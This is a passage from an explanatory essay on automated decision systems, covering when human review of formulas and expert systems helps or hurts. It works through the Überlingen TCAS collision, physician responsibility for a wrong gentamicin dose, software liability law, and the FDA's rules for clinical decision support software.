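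William Grove and colleagues confirmed the pattern in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while people did so in 6 to 16 percent. Using more experienced judges did not reverse the result. One likely reason is that a formula gives each piece of information the same weight every time, while an expert may judge the same file differently on two occasions.

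Meehl recognized an exception for cases where a person knows something decisive that the formula omits. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the formula aside. The same reasoning supports using such systems only as advisers.

Reviewers too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact missing from the formula that makes its prediction wrong. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and 200 are wrong. Ten of those errors involve a true broken leg, and a reviewer who overrides only those ten reduces the errors to 190. Now suppose the reviewer also overrides 90 other predictions because something about the person seems unusual, but is no better than chance at picking out the formula's mistakes. About 17 of these changes will correct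 an error and 73 will make a correct prediction wrong. The total rises to 246 errors, compared with 200 without any review.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reached this conclusion about real experts in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In the studies they reviewed, clinicians who could see a formula's result and override it generally did worse than the formula, because they found too many exceptions. The child maltreatment hotline is a partial counterexample, since its workers were more likely to override a risk score when it was wrong. This may have been because they had information about the family that the score did not include.

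The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. Across 370 results, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something, such as a text, showed more promise. Adding people tended to reduce performance when the AI alone was better than the people, but the combination tended to outperform both when the people were better.

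This is a strong case for letting an accurate program act alone, but only if someone has measured its accuracy. The formulas in Meehl's and Grove's studies mostly came from data on earlier cases, and the researchers compared the formulas' predictions with actual outcomes. Specialists wrote MYCIN's rules from their own judgment. Robodebt's rule was an administrative shortcut, and nobody could tell from its output, a demand for money, whether the person owed it. The research gives no reason to trust a formula merely because it is written down and consistent.

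Researchers can score a formula's predictions only against outcomes they can observe. A formula may predict accurately whether someone will miss a payment and still be unsuitable for deciding whether that person deserves a penalty. Researchers could check the prediction in Meehl's example, that someone will go to the movies, by seeing whether the person went. MiDAS had to distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, and no later event shows whether it did so correctly.

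### Collision avoidance in the air

Pilots normally follow the instructions of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a rule-based system, without reviewing them. TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. If they are likely to come too close, it first issues a traffic advisory, an alert to look out for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend.

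Pilots are expected to begin carrying out a resolution advisory within about five seconds, so despite its name, this is not advisory use. If two airliners approach head-on, each at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by a nautical mile every four seconds. When an advisory comes 35 seconds before they would meet, they are almost nine nautical miles apart, and a pilot may not be able to see the other aircraft or judge its path. By the time the pilot could check the advice by eye, it might be too late to act on it.

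Pilots should also follow TCAS because, when both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A pilot who overrides the instruction may steer into the path of a crew that is following its own. Review by one pilot is harmful here even if that pilot's judgment is usually good, because safety depends on what both crews do.

A collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, showed the danger on July 1, 2002. A Russian passenger jet carrying mostly children and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude at night. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. A Russian crew member pointed out the contradiction, but the jet kept descending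 as the controller had ordered, while the cargo crew followed TCAS and also descended. The collision killed all 71 people on the two planes.

The controller did not know what TCAS had advised the crews to do, and TCAS could not take the controller's order into account. The German investigators found that international rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same conflict had arisen over Japan in January 2001, when one of two airliners followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. They narrowly missed each other, and the violent maneuvers injured about 100 people.

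In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft does not respond as expected. Some newer airliners can carry out the advised maneuver automatically.

The Überlingen accident is evidence that a safety system needs a clear rule about whose instructions prevail, and that pilots, controllers and machines must all follow the same rule. It does not show that machines should always overrule people, since one accident is little evidence of how often either is right. The rules still give pilots a narrow power to refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take priority over it. These exceptions resemble Meehl's broken leg, but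 aviation authorities named the main ones in advance, so pilots do not have to invent them during an emergency.

### Must the reviewer be human?

A benefits office, unlike a pilot, has time for a second opinion, and it could now get one from a language model. Such a model has much of the everyday knowledge that expert systems lack. Given a description of how Robodebt worked, it could point out that students often earn most of their money in the holidays, or that a quarterly total does not show which weeks someone worked. It could also read every case without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

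Research on medical decisions gives this idea some support. *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that checked the record in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal with an explanation of any problem. Independent physicians who rated a sample of visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

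Ong and colleagues (2025) found that pharmacists working with a language model detected more of the potentially serious prescribing errors in a set of written cases than pharmacists working alone (*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties*).

In both studies the model acted as a critic and a health professional made the decision, so neither shows what would happen if a model could overrule a rule-based program. The PolicyGuard test gives reason to doubt that this would improve the results, because fixed rules combined with a language model did better than the model alone. If the model had been free to overrule the combined system, it might well have spoiled more answers than it corrected.

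The formula for human review also applies to an AI reviewer. Even a poor reviewer would help with a program as inaccurate as MiDAS. If a model had corrected half of the wrong computer-only findings and wrongly changed a tenth of the right ones, the share of wrong findings would have fallen from 85 to 44 percent, which is still far too high. If a program is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to more than 10 percent.

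An AI reviewer would also leave some of the old problems unsolved. If the file contains only an annual income, a model cannot work out which fortnights a woman was employed. It can detect the gap, and an agency could let it request her payslips, but the decision would then depend more on the payslips than on the model's common sense. A single model that reviews every case can also repeat the same mistaken assumption across the country, whereas a hundred caseworkers are likely to make more varied mistakes.

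A safer arrangement lets the model hold a case for human review but not decide it. Suppose a program handles 10,000 cases and is wrong in 100. A model flags 80 of the errors and also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 right answers, which is 495 cases. People then examine 575 cases instead of 10,000. Twenty errors still get through, and the reviewers may miss some of the 80. A false flag only delays a case, unless the reviewer changes the right answer to a wrong one. An agency would need to test the model on its own cases to find out whether it performs this well.

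Some decisions call for a person for reasons other than accuracy. After Michigan turned off automatic fraud findings, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) told states that agency staff must make every finding of fraud, because such findings involve judging credibility and intent. A model may become better than staff at predicting who has lied, but a government would still have to decide whether it should accuse someone of fraud on the basis of a prediction.

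### Conditions for acting alone

Before a rule-based system acts alone, its designers should test it for safety by comparing its answers with the correct ones on a random sample of the cases it will handle, including unusual ones. A small sample would have been enough in Michigan. If 85 percent of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, the chance that five randomly chosen findings were all right was less than one in 10,000. Somebody also has to check that the rule is lawful, since a program can apply an unlawful rule without error.

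The people who run the system must then find out quickly when it goes wrong. When hospital software releases routine blood results, a surprising result can lead a physician to repeat the test. With MiDAS, however, wrong findings brought in money just as right ones did. Kohl reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after the system started. A manager could easily have mistaken this growth for success in catching fraud.

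Letting a program act without review is easier to defend when the agency can undo the harm. The agency can correct a small overpayment in the next month's benefit, but refunding a wrongly collected debt does not restore a lost home. According to Carr, people whom MiDAS accused lost homes to foreclosure and went bankrupt. An agency might therefore let a program approve clear claims by itself but have it send every proposed refusal, debt or accusation to a person. Some people would receive money they should not have, but the agency could limit the amount that the program may approve.

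A lack of time justifies skipping human review only when waiting would cause harm. Waiting would cause harm with TCAS, but not with Robodebt, which pursued alleged overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. Spending a few more weeks asking employers for payslips would have made little difference to the government. The U.S. Department of Labor now requires states to make this kind of check by contacting both the employer and the claimant about weekly earnings before establishing an overpayment.

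Finally, people need to be able to appeal before a decision harms them. Michigan gave claimants 30 days to challenge a fraud finding, and Kohl writes that a wrong finding became final after that even if the notice had never arrived. Under a court settlement described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send findings by mail as well as email and not to collect while an appeal is pending.

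An appeal should also lead the agency to correct the rule. If only one wronged person in a hundred appeals, correcting the rule can protect the other 99. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it on other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency tell senior officials about tribunal cases with significant legal implications. It also recommended that the government publish the rules of automated systems so that independent experts could examine them, and consider giving some body the power to audit such systems.

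A system need not meet every condition equally well. Nobody can appeal against a TCAS resolution advisory or reverse a collision, but TCAS has a narrow task and has been tested extensively, pilots have no time for discussion, and an unnecessary advisory usually causes only a brief change of altitude. A program that launched missiles on warning would leave just as little time for discussion, but its designers could not test it on real attacks, and a single false alarm like the one at Thule could start a nuclear war.

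## Who is responsible when an expert system advises and a person decides

Nobody expects a pilot to second-guess TCAS, so few people would blame one who had an accident by following its instruction. A physician who follows a prescribing program is in a different position, because the program's advice has no effect until the physician signs the order. Defenders of advisory use argue that this is an advantage even if the physician catches no errors, because an identifiable person made the decision and can answer for it if something goes wrong.

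### The argument from control and knowledge

Suppose a hospital's program recommends 350 milligrams of the antibiotic gentamicin a day for a 70-year-old woman with a serious infection. The dose would suit someone of her weight with healthy kidneys, but hers clear the drug slowly. A physician approves the order at three in the morning. Over the next week the drug builds up in her blood and permanently damages her hearing.

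On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome if they had control over it and knew what they were doing, or could reasonably have found out. The physician could have refused the dose and looked up the patient's kidney tests. The program cannot justify itself to the patient's family or pay damages. So the physician is responsible for the prescription, just as if the dose had come from a textbook.

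The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers disagree about the exact conditions for moral responsibility. It also warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which is mainly about who must legally compensate the victim. The hospital might have to pay for the woman's injury even if nobody there deserves blame, and a blameless physician may still owe her an explanation.

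The argument fails if the physician lacked the knowledge or the control it assumes. Even a physician who had both is not necessarily the only person responsible, since more than one person can deserve blame.

### Other people behind the dose

The program in this example has a rule that lowers the dose for patients with poor kidney function. The rule should apply when a standard measure of kidney function falls below 60, but it applies only below 30. The woman's result is 45. Several people could have caused this mistake or let it stand.

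| Person or organization | Possible part in the mistake | What they can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist whom the builders consulted | Gave 30 as the threshold | Whether the rule was medically sound at the time |
| Knowledge engineer, who turns the specialist's knowledge into rules | Entered 30 when the specialist had said 60 | Whether the rule matches what the specialist said |
| Vendor | Heard about the error from another hospital and did not correct it | Testing, warnings and corrections |
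| Hospital | Never installed the corrected version, or left the physician no time to check | Choice of program, updates, training and staffing |
| Physician | Did not look at the kidney test | The decision about this patient |

*What does it mean to provide decision support* (Richard, Mayag and colleagues, 2020) names similar sources of error in diagnostic programs. A programmer may make a technical mistake, the experts may supply rules that other physicians would consider dangerous, or the physician may use the program wrongly. More than one of these can happen at once. If 30 was the accepted threshold when the builders asked, the specialist did nothing wrong, and the fault lies with whoever should have kept the rule up to date or, if nobody had that job, with the organization that failed to assign it.

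The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many contributors the problem of "many hands". It is one of four barriers to accountability that she described in 1996 and that *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits. The second is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, which would make the wrong threshold look like bad luck instead of poor testing. The third is the tendency to blame the computer, which may keep people from asking who set the threshold. The fourth is that software companies often own a product while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service.

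Written rules make the problem of many hands easier to deal with. If a program records each rule's author, as MYCIN did, an investigator can find out who supplied the number 30. But a missing rule has no author, so if the program had no rule about kidney function, the investigator would have to ask who should have thought of one. The same difficulty arises when each rule is sound but a combination of them causes harm that nobody foresaw.

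### Whether the physician could have known

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 1998 that some users of expert systems are not morally responsible for the disasters they help to cause, because they are in a state he called "epistemic enslavement". *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) explains and disputes this argument.

An enslaved user, in this sense, has good reason to trust the system but cannot judge whether a particular output is true. The user's circumstances also rule out questioning it. Nobody can follow everything the computers are doing, the user must decide at once without outside help, and the system may contain errors that testing has not revealed. Such a user does not know the grounds for the system's claims and so cannot fully justify acting on them. Van den Hoven regards the ability to justify one's actions as part of being morally autonomous, and concludes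 that such users are not responsible for the result.

The physician on the night shift might qualify if the screen showed only a dose, no pharmacist was on duty and the patient needed treatment immediately.

Rooksby objects that, apart from the time pressure, this condition is extremely common. People rely on mechanics, toolmakers and opticians without being able to check their work. If such dependence removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than most people assume.

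She also denies that the system compels belief. An air traffic controller may see an aircraft heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. The controller may not believe the computer but may still act on its information, because the computer is usually more reliable than a glance out of the window. If an accident follows, the controller's defense is that deferring was reasonable in the circumstances, not that there was no choice. Investigators can examine whether it was reasonable.

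Even a user who cannot help believing something false may have a choice about what to do next. Rooksby describes a case in France in which police shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. The officers may have had no way to discover the mistake, but they did not have to shoot. Similarly, the physician may have had no reason to doubt the gentamicin dose, but could still have ordered a blood test for the next day to see whether the drug was building up.

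Rooksby's objections refute the claim that enslaved users are never responsible. Her police example is less helpful for advisory systems, because the computer gave the officers a fact and they decided how to respond, while a prescribing program recommends an action. She accepts that a user may have no real choice when a system gives orders. A recommended dose is somewhere between a fact and an order, and is closer to an order if the hospital questions every refusal to follow it.

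A better test of the physician's responsibility is whether reasonable effort would have revealed the mistake or limited the harm. If the kidney result was on the same screen, the physician has little excuse for not knowing it. If the laboratory had not yet reported it, not knowing it excuses the first dose but not a week of doses. By this test, a clearer explanation increases the physician's responsibility, because a program that prints "kidney function 45, above the threshold of 30, no reduction" gives the physician a fair chance to see the error.

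### Whether the physician was in control

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation, by taking the blame for a failure that the operator barely controlled.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which Smith had cited as an example of people failing to act appropriately. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers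 nevertheless blamed human error in their early reports, meaning the operators' errors, not the designers' or managers'.

In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, ice blocked the speed sensors and the flight computer handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

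American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish argues that, under these rules, the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

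She contrasts these accidents with those involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the 1980s. The machine's display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians could not have known about the fault, and the blame went mainly to the manufacturer. An operator who knows nothing about a fault may therefore escape blame. Physicians reviewing a program's advice are more exposed to blame because they have some information and some formal authority.

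Elish selected a few famous accidents and relied partly on press coverage, so her work does not show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. It also does not clear the operators completely, since she accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. But the cases show that a person can have the final say on paper without much control in practice. The Polish job advisors whose managers discouraged overrides were in much the same situation. So is the hospital's physician if the hospital expects 40 approvals an hour, because the hospital has then made most of the decisions itself.

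### Advising someone who is already responsible

Physicians remain responsible for their patients when a program advises them. Richard and colleagues, who worked with the public hospitals of Lyon, examined why this makes diagnostic programs hard to introduce. A program that recommends a diagnosis in a routine consultation repeats work that a competent physician has to do anyway. The physician must also check the recommendation, because nobody else is there to notice if it is wrong. The program can thus add to the physician's workload without reducing the physician's responsibility.

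Richard and colleagues cite studies in which physicians overrode between 54 and 91 percent of the recommendations from advisory programs. They link this poor acceptance partly to responsibility, but the figures do not show how many of the recommendations were worth following.

Their alternative is "adjustive" support, which gives physicians relevant facts when they need them and leaves the conclusion to them. In an earlier study, the group observed hormone specialists' consultations and analyzed more than 12,000 logged events. They found that important steps, such as choosing a prescription, depended heavily on the patient data the physician had gathered by then. In the gentamicin case, the hospital's software would just show the latest kidney result beside the space for the dose.

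This arrangement makes responsibility clearer, because the physician chooses the dose. It is a disadvantage when a program could adjust the dose and the physician does not know how. It also shifts some responsibility to the people who choose what to display, since a screen that omitted the kidney test would be as dangerous as a wrong rule. Richard and colleagues recommend the approach only for routine consultations with competent physicians. They accept that guideline-based advice suits places where medical training is deficient, and that learned models suit tasks at which the models clearly outperform people.

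### Liability for following or ignoring advice

In the 1980s, nobody knew how courts would treat expert systems. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked about the legal status of programs that give medical advice and how physicians could tell whether one was safe, and they found few definite answers. Accountability was also a question for that year's panel on the limits of expert systems. Later commentators expected courts to apply the ordinary rules of medical negligence, under which a patient must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. They expected strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to apply only in special circumstances, because the programs had features of both a product and a service.

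Physicians could also face legal risk for not using a computer. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989) warned in *Computers in medicine* that courts might hold physicians liable for failing to use an accessible technology that reduced the risk to patients, even if it was not yet widespread.

English law still works much as those writers expected. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the main test for negligence comes from two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis.

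Berz argues that a doctor has no general duty to follow a program just because it is more accurate than doctors on average. In her view, such a duty could arise only if the hospital may lawfully use the program, an authority such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its advice. A doctor who then rejects the advice needs a reason, such as that the patient is unlike those the program was designed for. Following an endorsed program is normally reasonable, but it may be negligent if the advice conflicts with other signs or the program has known limitations. The physician in the gentamicin case would therefore find it hard to defend the order if the kidney result was in the file.

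Her article is mainly about opaque learned models, and parts of it propose what courts should do. A rule-based program satisfies her third condition more easily because it can print the rule it applied. If courts accept her approach, users of such programs may find it harder to justify ignoring good advice or following bad advice.

American plaintiffs face a similar test. They must show that a physician's decision to follow or depart from a model's output was unreasonable, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). An academic analysis reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* finds that this test gives physicians a poor incentive. The table shows what happens when the law protects physicians who keep to standard care and a physician either follows the program or rejects it and chooses the opposite kind of dose.

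| Program's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, right for the patient | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Standard dose, wrong for the patient | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual dose, right for the patient | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Unusual dose, wrong for the patient | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

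A physician who always gives the standard dose is never liable, whatever the program recommends. The safest legal course for physicians is to use the program only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and to ignore an unusual suggestion even when it is correct. Fear of liability can therefore lead reviewers to reject more correct recommendations. The *Bolitho* test weakens this incentive in England, because following an established practice no longer protects a doctor if the practice has become illogical.

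### Liability for the software

The woman might also sue the vendor. American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, particularly if it only informs or advises, according to *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which concerned a program for preventing heart disease. Under the software license, the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on those matters.

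Hogan Lovells suggests that companies could reduce their legal risk by making clear that their tools do not replace a physician's independent judgment. This is a sensible instruction for users, but it can also leave the physician to take the blame for failures they had little control over. A vendor can put the disclaimer in a license without knowing whether the clinic's staff have time to exercise that judgment.

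Such terms do not always protect a vendor. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a patient sued Cerner in 2020 over a system hospitals used to enter medical orders. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) reports that the court found the plaintiffs had a viable claim that a defective user interface had misled physicians. This finding did not establish that Cerner was at fault, but the physicians' role did not end the case. ACSH adds that patients may also sue a hospital over how it selected, maintained or updated its software.

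Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for a blog on defending product liability cases, thinks courts are becoming less reluctant to treat software as a product. In 2024 a federal court in Florida treated a dating app as a product, partly because the company had designed and mass-marketed it for profit. The same reasoning would cover most commercial prescribing programs. Courts have still decided few cases about medical advice. Stanford HAI's researchers reviewed 803 cases and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them from outside health care.

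Who gets sued may depend on the kind of mistake. Medical Economics (2025) quotes the law professor David Simon, who expects most early claims to target manufacturers. He expects claims to involve doctors mainly when a device works properly but they depart from standard care in using it. On that view, the vendor would face the claim if the program had the wrong threshold, and the physician would face it for using an adult dosing program for a child.

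European law now treats software as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to hold manufacturers liable for damage that defective products cause to people, even without proof that the manufacturers were careless. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive treats software developers as manufacturers. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, so programs in use before then generally stay under the older rules.

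Under the directive, the woman would have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The physician's approval alone would not clear the vendor, because a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the injury. Lanphear adds that the directive bars companies from excluding this liability by contract. A hospital that substantially changes the program, for example by rewriting its dosing rules, may become liable for the changes.

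The directive does less for people harmed by other kinds of expert system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive's no-fault liability covers injury to people but not lost money. A family that loses a benefit because a program miscounted its household would need another legal route.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Berz criticizes the proposal's assumption that cases where a doctor acts on a machine's advice pose no special difficulty for liability law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

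### What a clear line of responsibility needs

A hospital can settle in advance many of the questions about fault that a court may take years to decide. Each order needs one named person who decides, because if a physician and a pharmacist both sign, each may assume the other has checked the patient's kidney function. Naming the physician means the physician must explain the decision, but it does not make the physician solely to blame for it.

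That person also needs real power to refuse the program's advice, which includes access to the patient's results, enough time to read them and no penalty for a reasonable objection. If the hospital cannot meet these conditions, it should accept responsibility for the advice as though the program acted alone.

The hospital should record the advice, the version of the rules, the facts the program used and the physician's reason for accepting or rejecting the advice. Otherwise the vendor might correct the threshold after the injury, and nobody could show what the physician had seen. Missing records can also count against the party that should have kept them. Berz cites a 2010 case in which the court judged a worker's evidence more favorably because the employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements. In a 2012 case, however, a judge refused to draw an adverse conclusion from a missing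 call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

The EU's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Six months is short for a medical record, since patients can often sue several years after an injury.

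The knowledge base needs an owner with the authority to change or withdraw a rule. Van den Hoven thought that users have a duty to make sure they can do their work without causing harm, which would include checking the system. Rooksby replies that this is too much to expect of them, because most employees cannot find faults in software and a junior employee can hardly investigate information from a superior. She assigns the duty first to the organization, which can then delegate it to particular people and give them time and training for it.

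The owner needs to hear about the errors that reviewers correct as well as those that injure someone. AIhub observes that people in the crumple zone prevent many failures by quietly correcting a system's mistakes, and that the system then gets credit for being reliable. Ten physicians might each notice that gentamicin doses look too high for patients with poor kidneys, lower them and say nothing. The eleventh might then approve the dose that harms the woman. If the first physician's reason had reached someone who could change the program's 30 to 60, the program would have given the other ten the right advice.

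## How the law separates advice from automated decision

Lawmakers often regulate a program less strictly if a person makes the final decision. They reason that a reviewer who can reject bad recommendations gives the public some protection. But an organization can easily require a signature without making sure anyone reviews the advice, so the law has to define what counts as advice.

### Medical software in the United States

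The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Makers of many devices need its clearance or approval before they can sell them. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria that such software must meet:

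1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support a health professional, or give recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
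4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern the program's inputs. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. An expert system that works from facts in a patient's record can meet both criteria, while a program that analyzes X-rays cannot, however well it explains its conclusions.

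Under the third criterion, the user must be a professional, so a program that people with diabetes use to calculate their own insulin doses is a device.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the program. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data. The agency illustrates the criterion with two programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it identifies the studies that best match the patient and makes the full reports available. The depression program does neither, so it is a device, even if its rankings are just as good.

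Expert systems can often meet this criterion more easily than learned models because they can print the rule they applied and its source. But the FDA also expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". If Smith's argument about incomplete models is right, no developer can guarantee this. A physician reading a list of inputs can notice an omission only if they already know of the missing fact.

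The exemption also does not cover software used in transfusing blood to help prevent disease. The antibody-identification program from the blood-bank experiments would therefore probably not qualify, even though it is one of the few critiquing systems that researchers have tested directly.

### One drug on both sides of the line

Digoxin is a heart drug that can be dangerous if too much builds up in the body or the patient's potassium is low. The FDA gives two examples of software that deals with it. One warns a physician prescribing digoxin that the patient's potassium or magnesium is low. The other uses the patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and digoxin blood level to assess the likelihood of poisoning, and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. A developer could write either program as a few if-then rules.

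| Criterion | Warning about low potassium | Program that indicates the antidote |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports a professional's judgment | Met: the physician decides how to respond | Not met: it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment |
| 4. Allows independent review | Met if the program shows the basis for the warning | Not met: the decision is urgent |
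| Result | Not a device | Device |

Suppose a patient's potassium is 3.0 and the laboratory's lower limit is 3.5. If the warning shows both numbers and the source of the rule, the physician can check it in seconds and then correct the potassium, change the dose or choose another drug. In a suspected poisoning, the physician may not have time to examine the reasoning behind the advice, so the FDA keeps its power to demand evidence about the program itself. Pilots using TCAS, the collision avoidance system, also lack time to review its advice and have to rely on earlier testing.

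MYCIN would have been harder to classify. Its users were physicians, it worked from facts they typed in, and it could print each rule with a justification. But it recommended a particular combination of drugs and doses, and meningitis can require treatment before the laboratory identifies the cause. The FDA would probably have called it a device under the third and fourth criteria, despite its explanations.

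### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, a program that gave a single specific recommendation was a device, while one that gave a list of options could be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the agency was adding conditions that were arguably not in the statute. The guidance also gave developers an incentive to show a second option, even a poor one.

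The revised guidance of January 6, 2026, keeps the rule that a specific recommendation fails the third criterion. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. If the program also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would still regulate it.

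The FDA's guidance promises not to enforce the rules, but it does not bind the agency. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The program cannot determine this, because it never suggests a treatment that its rules leave out, such as the fluids in McCarthy's cholera example.

The 2022 guidance also treated software that supports urgent decisions as failing the third criterion. The January 6 version moved this concern to the fourth criterion but kept some of the old wording, so the FDA reissued the document on January 29 to remove it. Faruq and Deoras, two FDA officials, confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

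The move matters in practice because the FDA excuses only a failure of the third criterion. A program that makes urgent recommendations also fails the fourth, so it is still subject to regulation. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate one that used the same facts to predict the risk over the next 24 hours.

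The FDA justifies this distinction by citing automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. Its only reference on this point is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings. Later research supports the concern but suggests that extra time is not enough, since the students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong instructions even though checking took only a glance.

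A physician may have the time and information to review a recommendation and still rely primarily on it. The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a developer can meet it without showing that physicians actually review the advice. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing. That testing would better show whether physicians review the advice if it included wrong recommendations and counted how many of them the physicians rejected.

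### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies to systems that use written rules as well as to learned models. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

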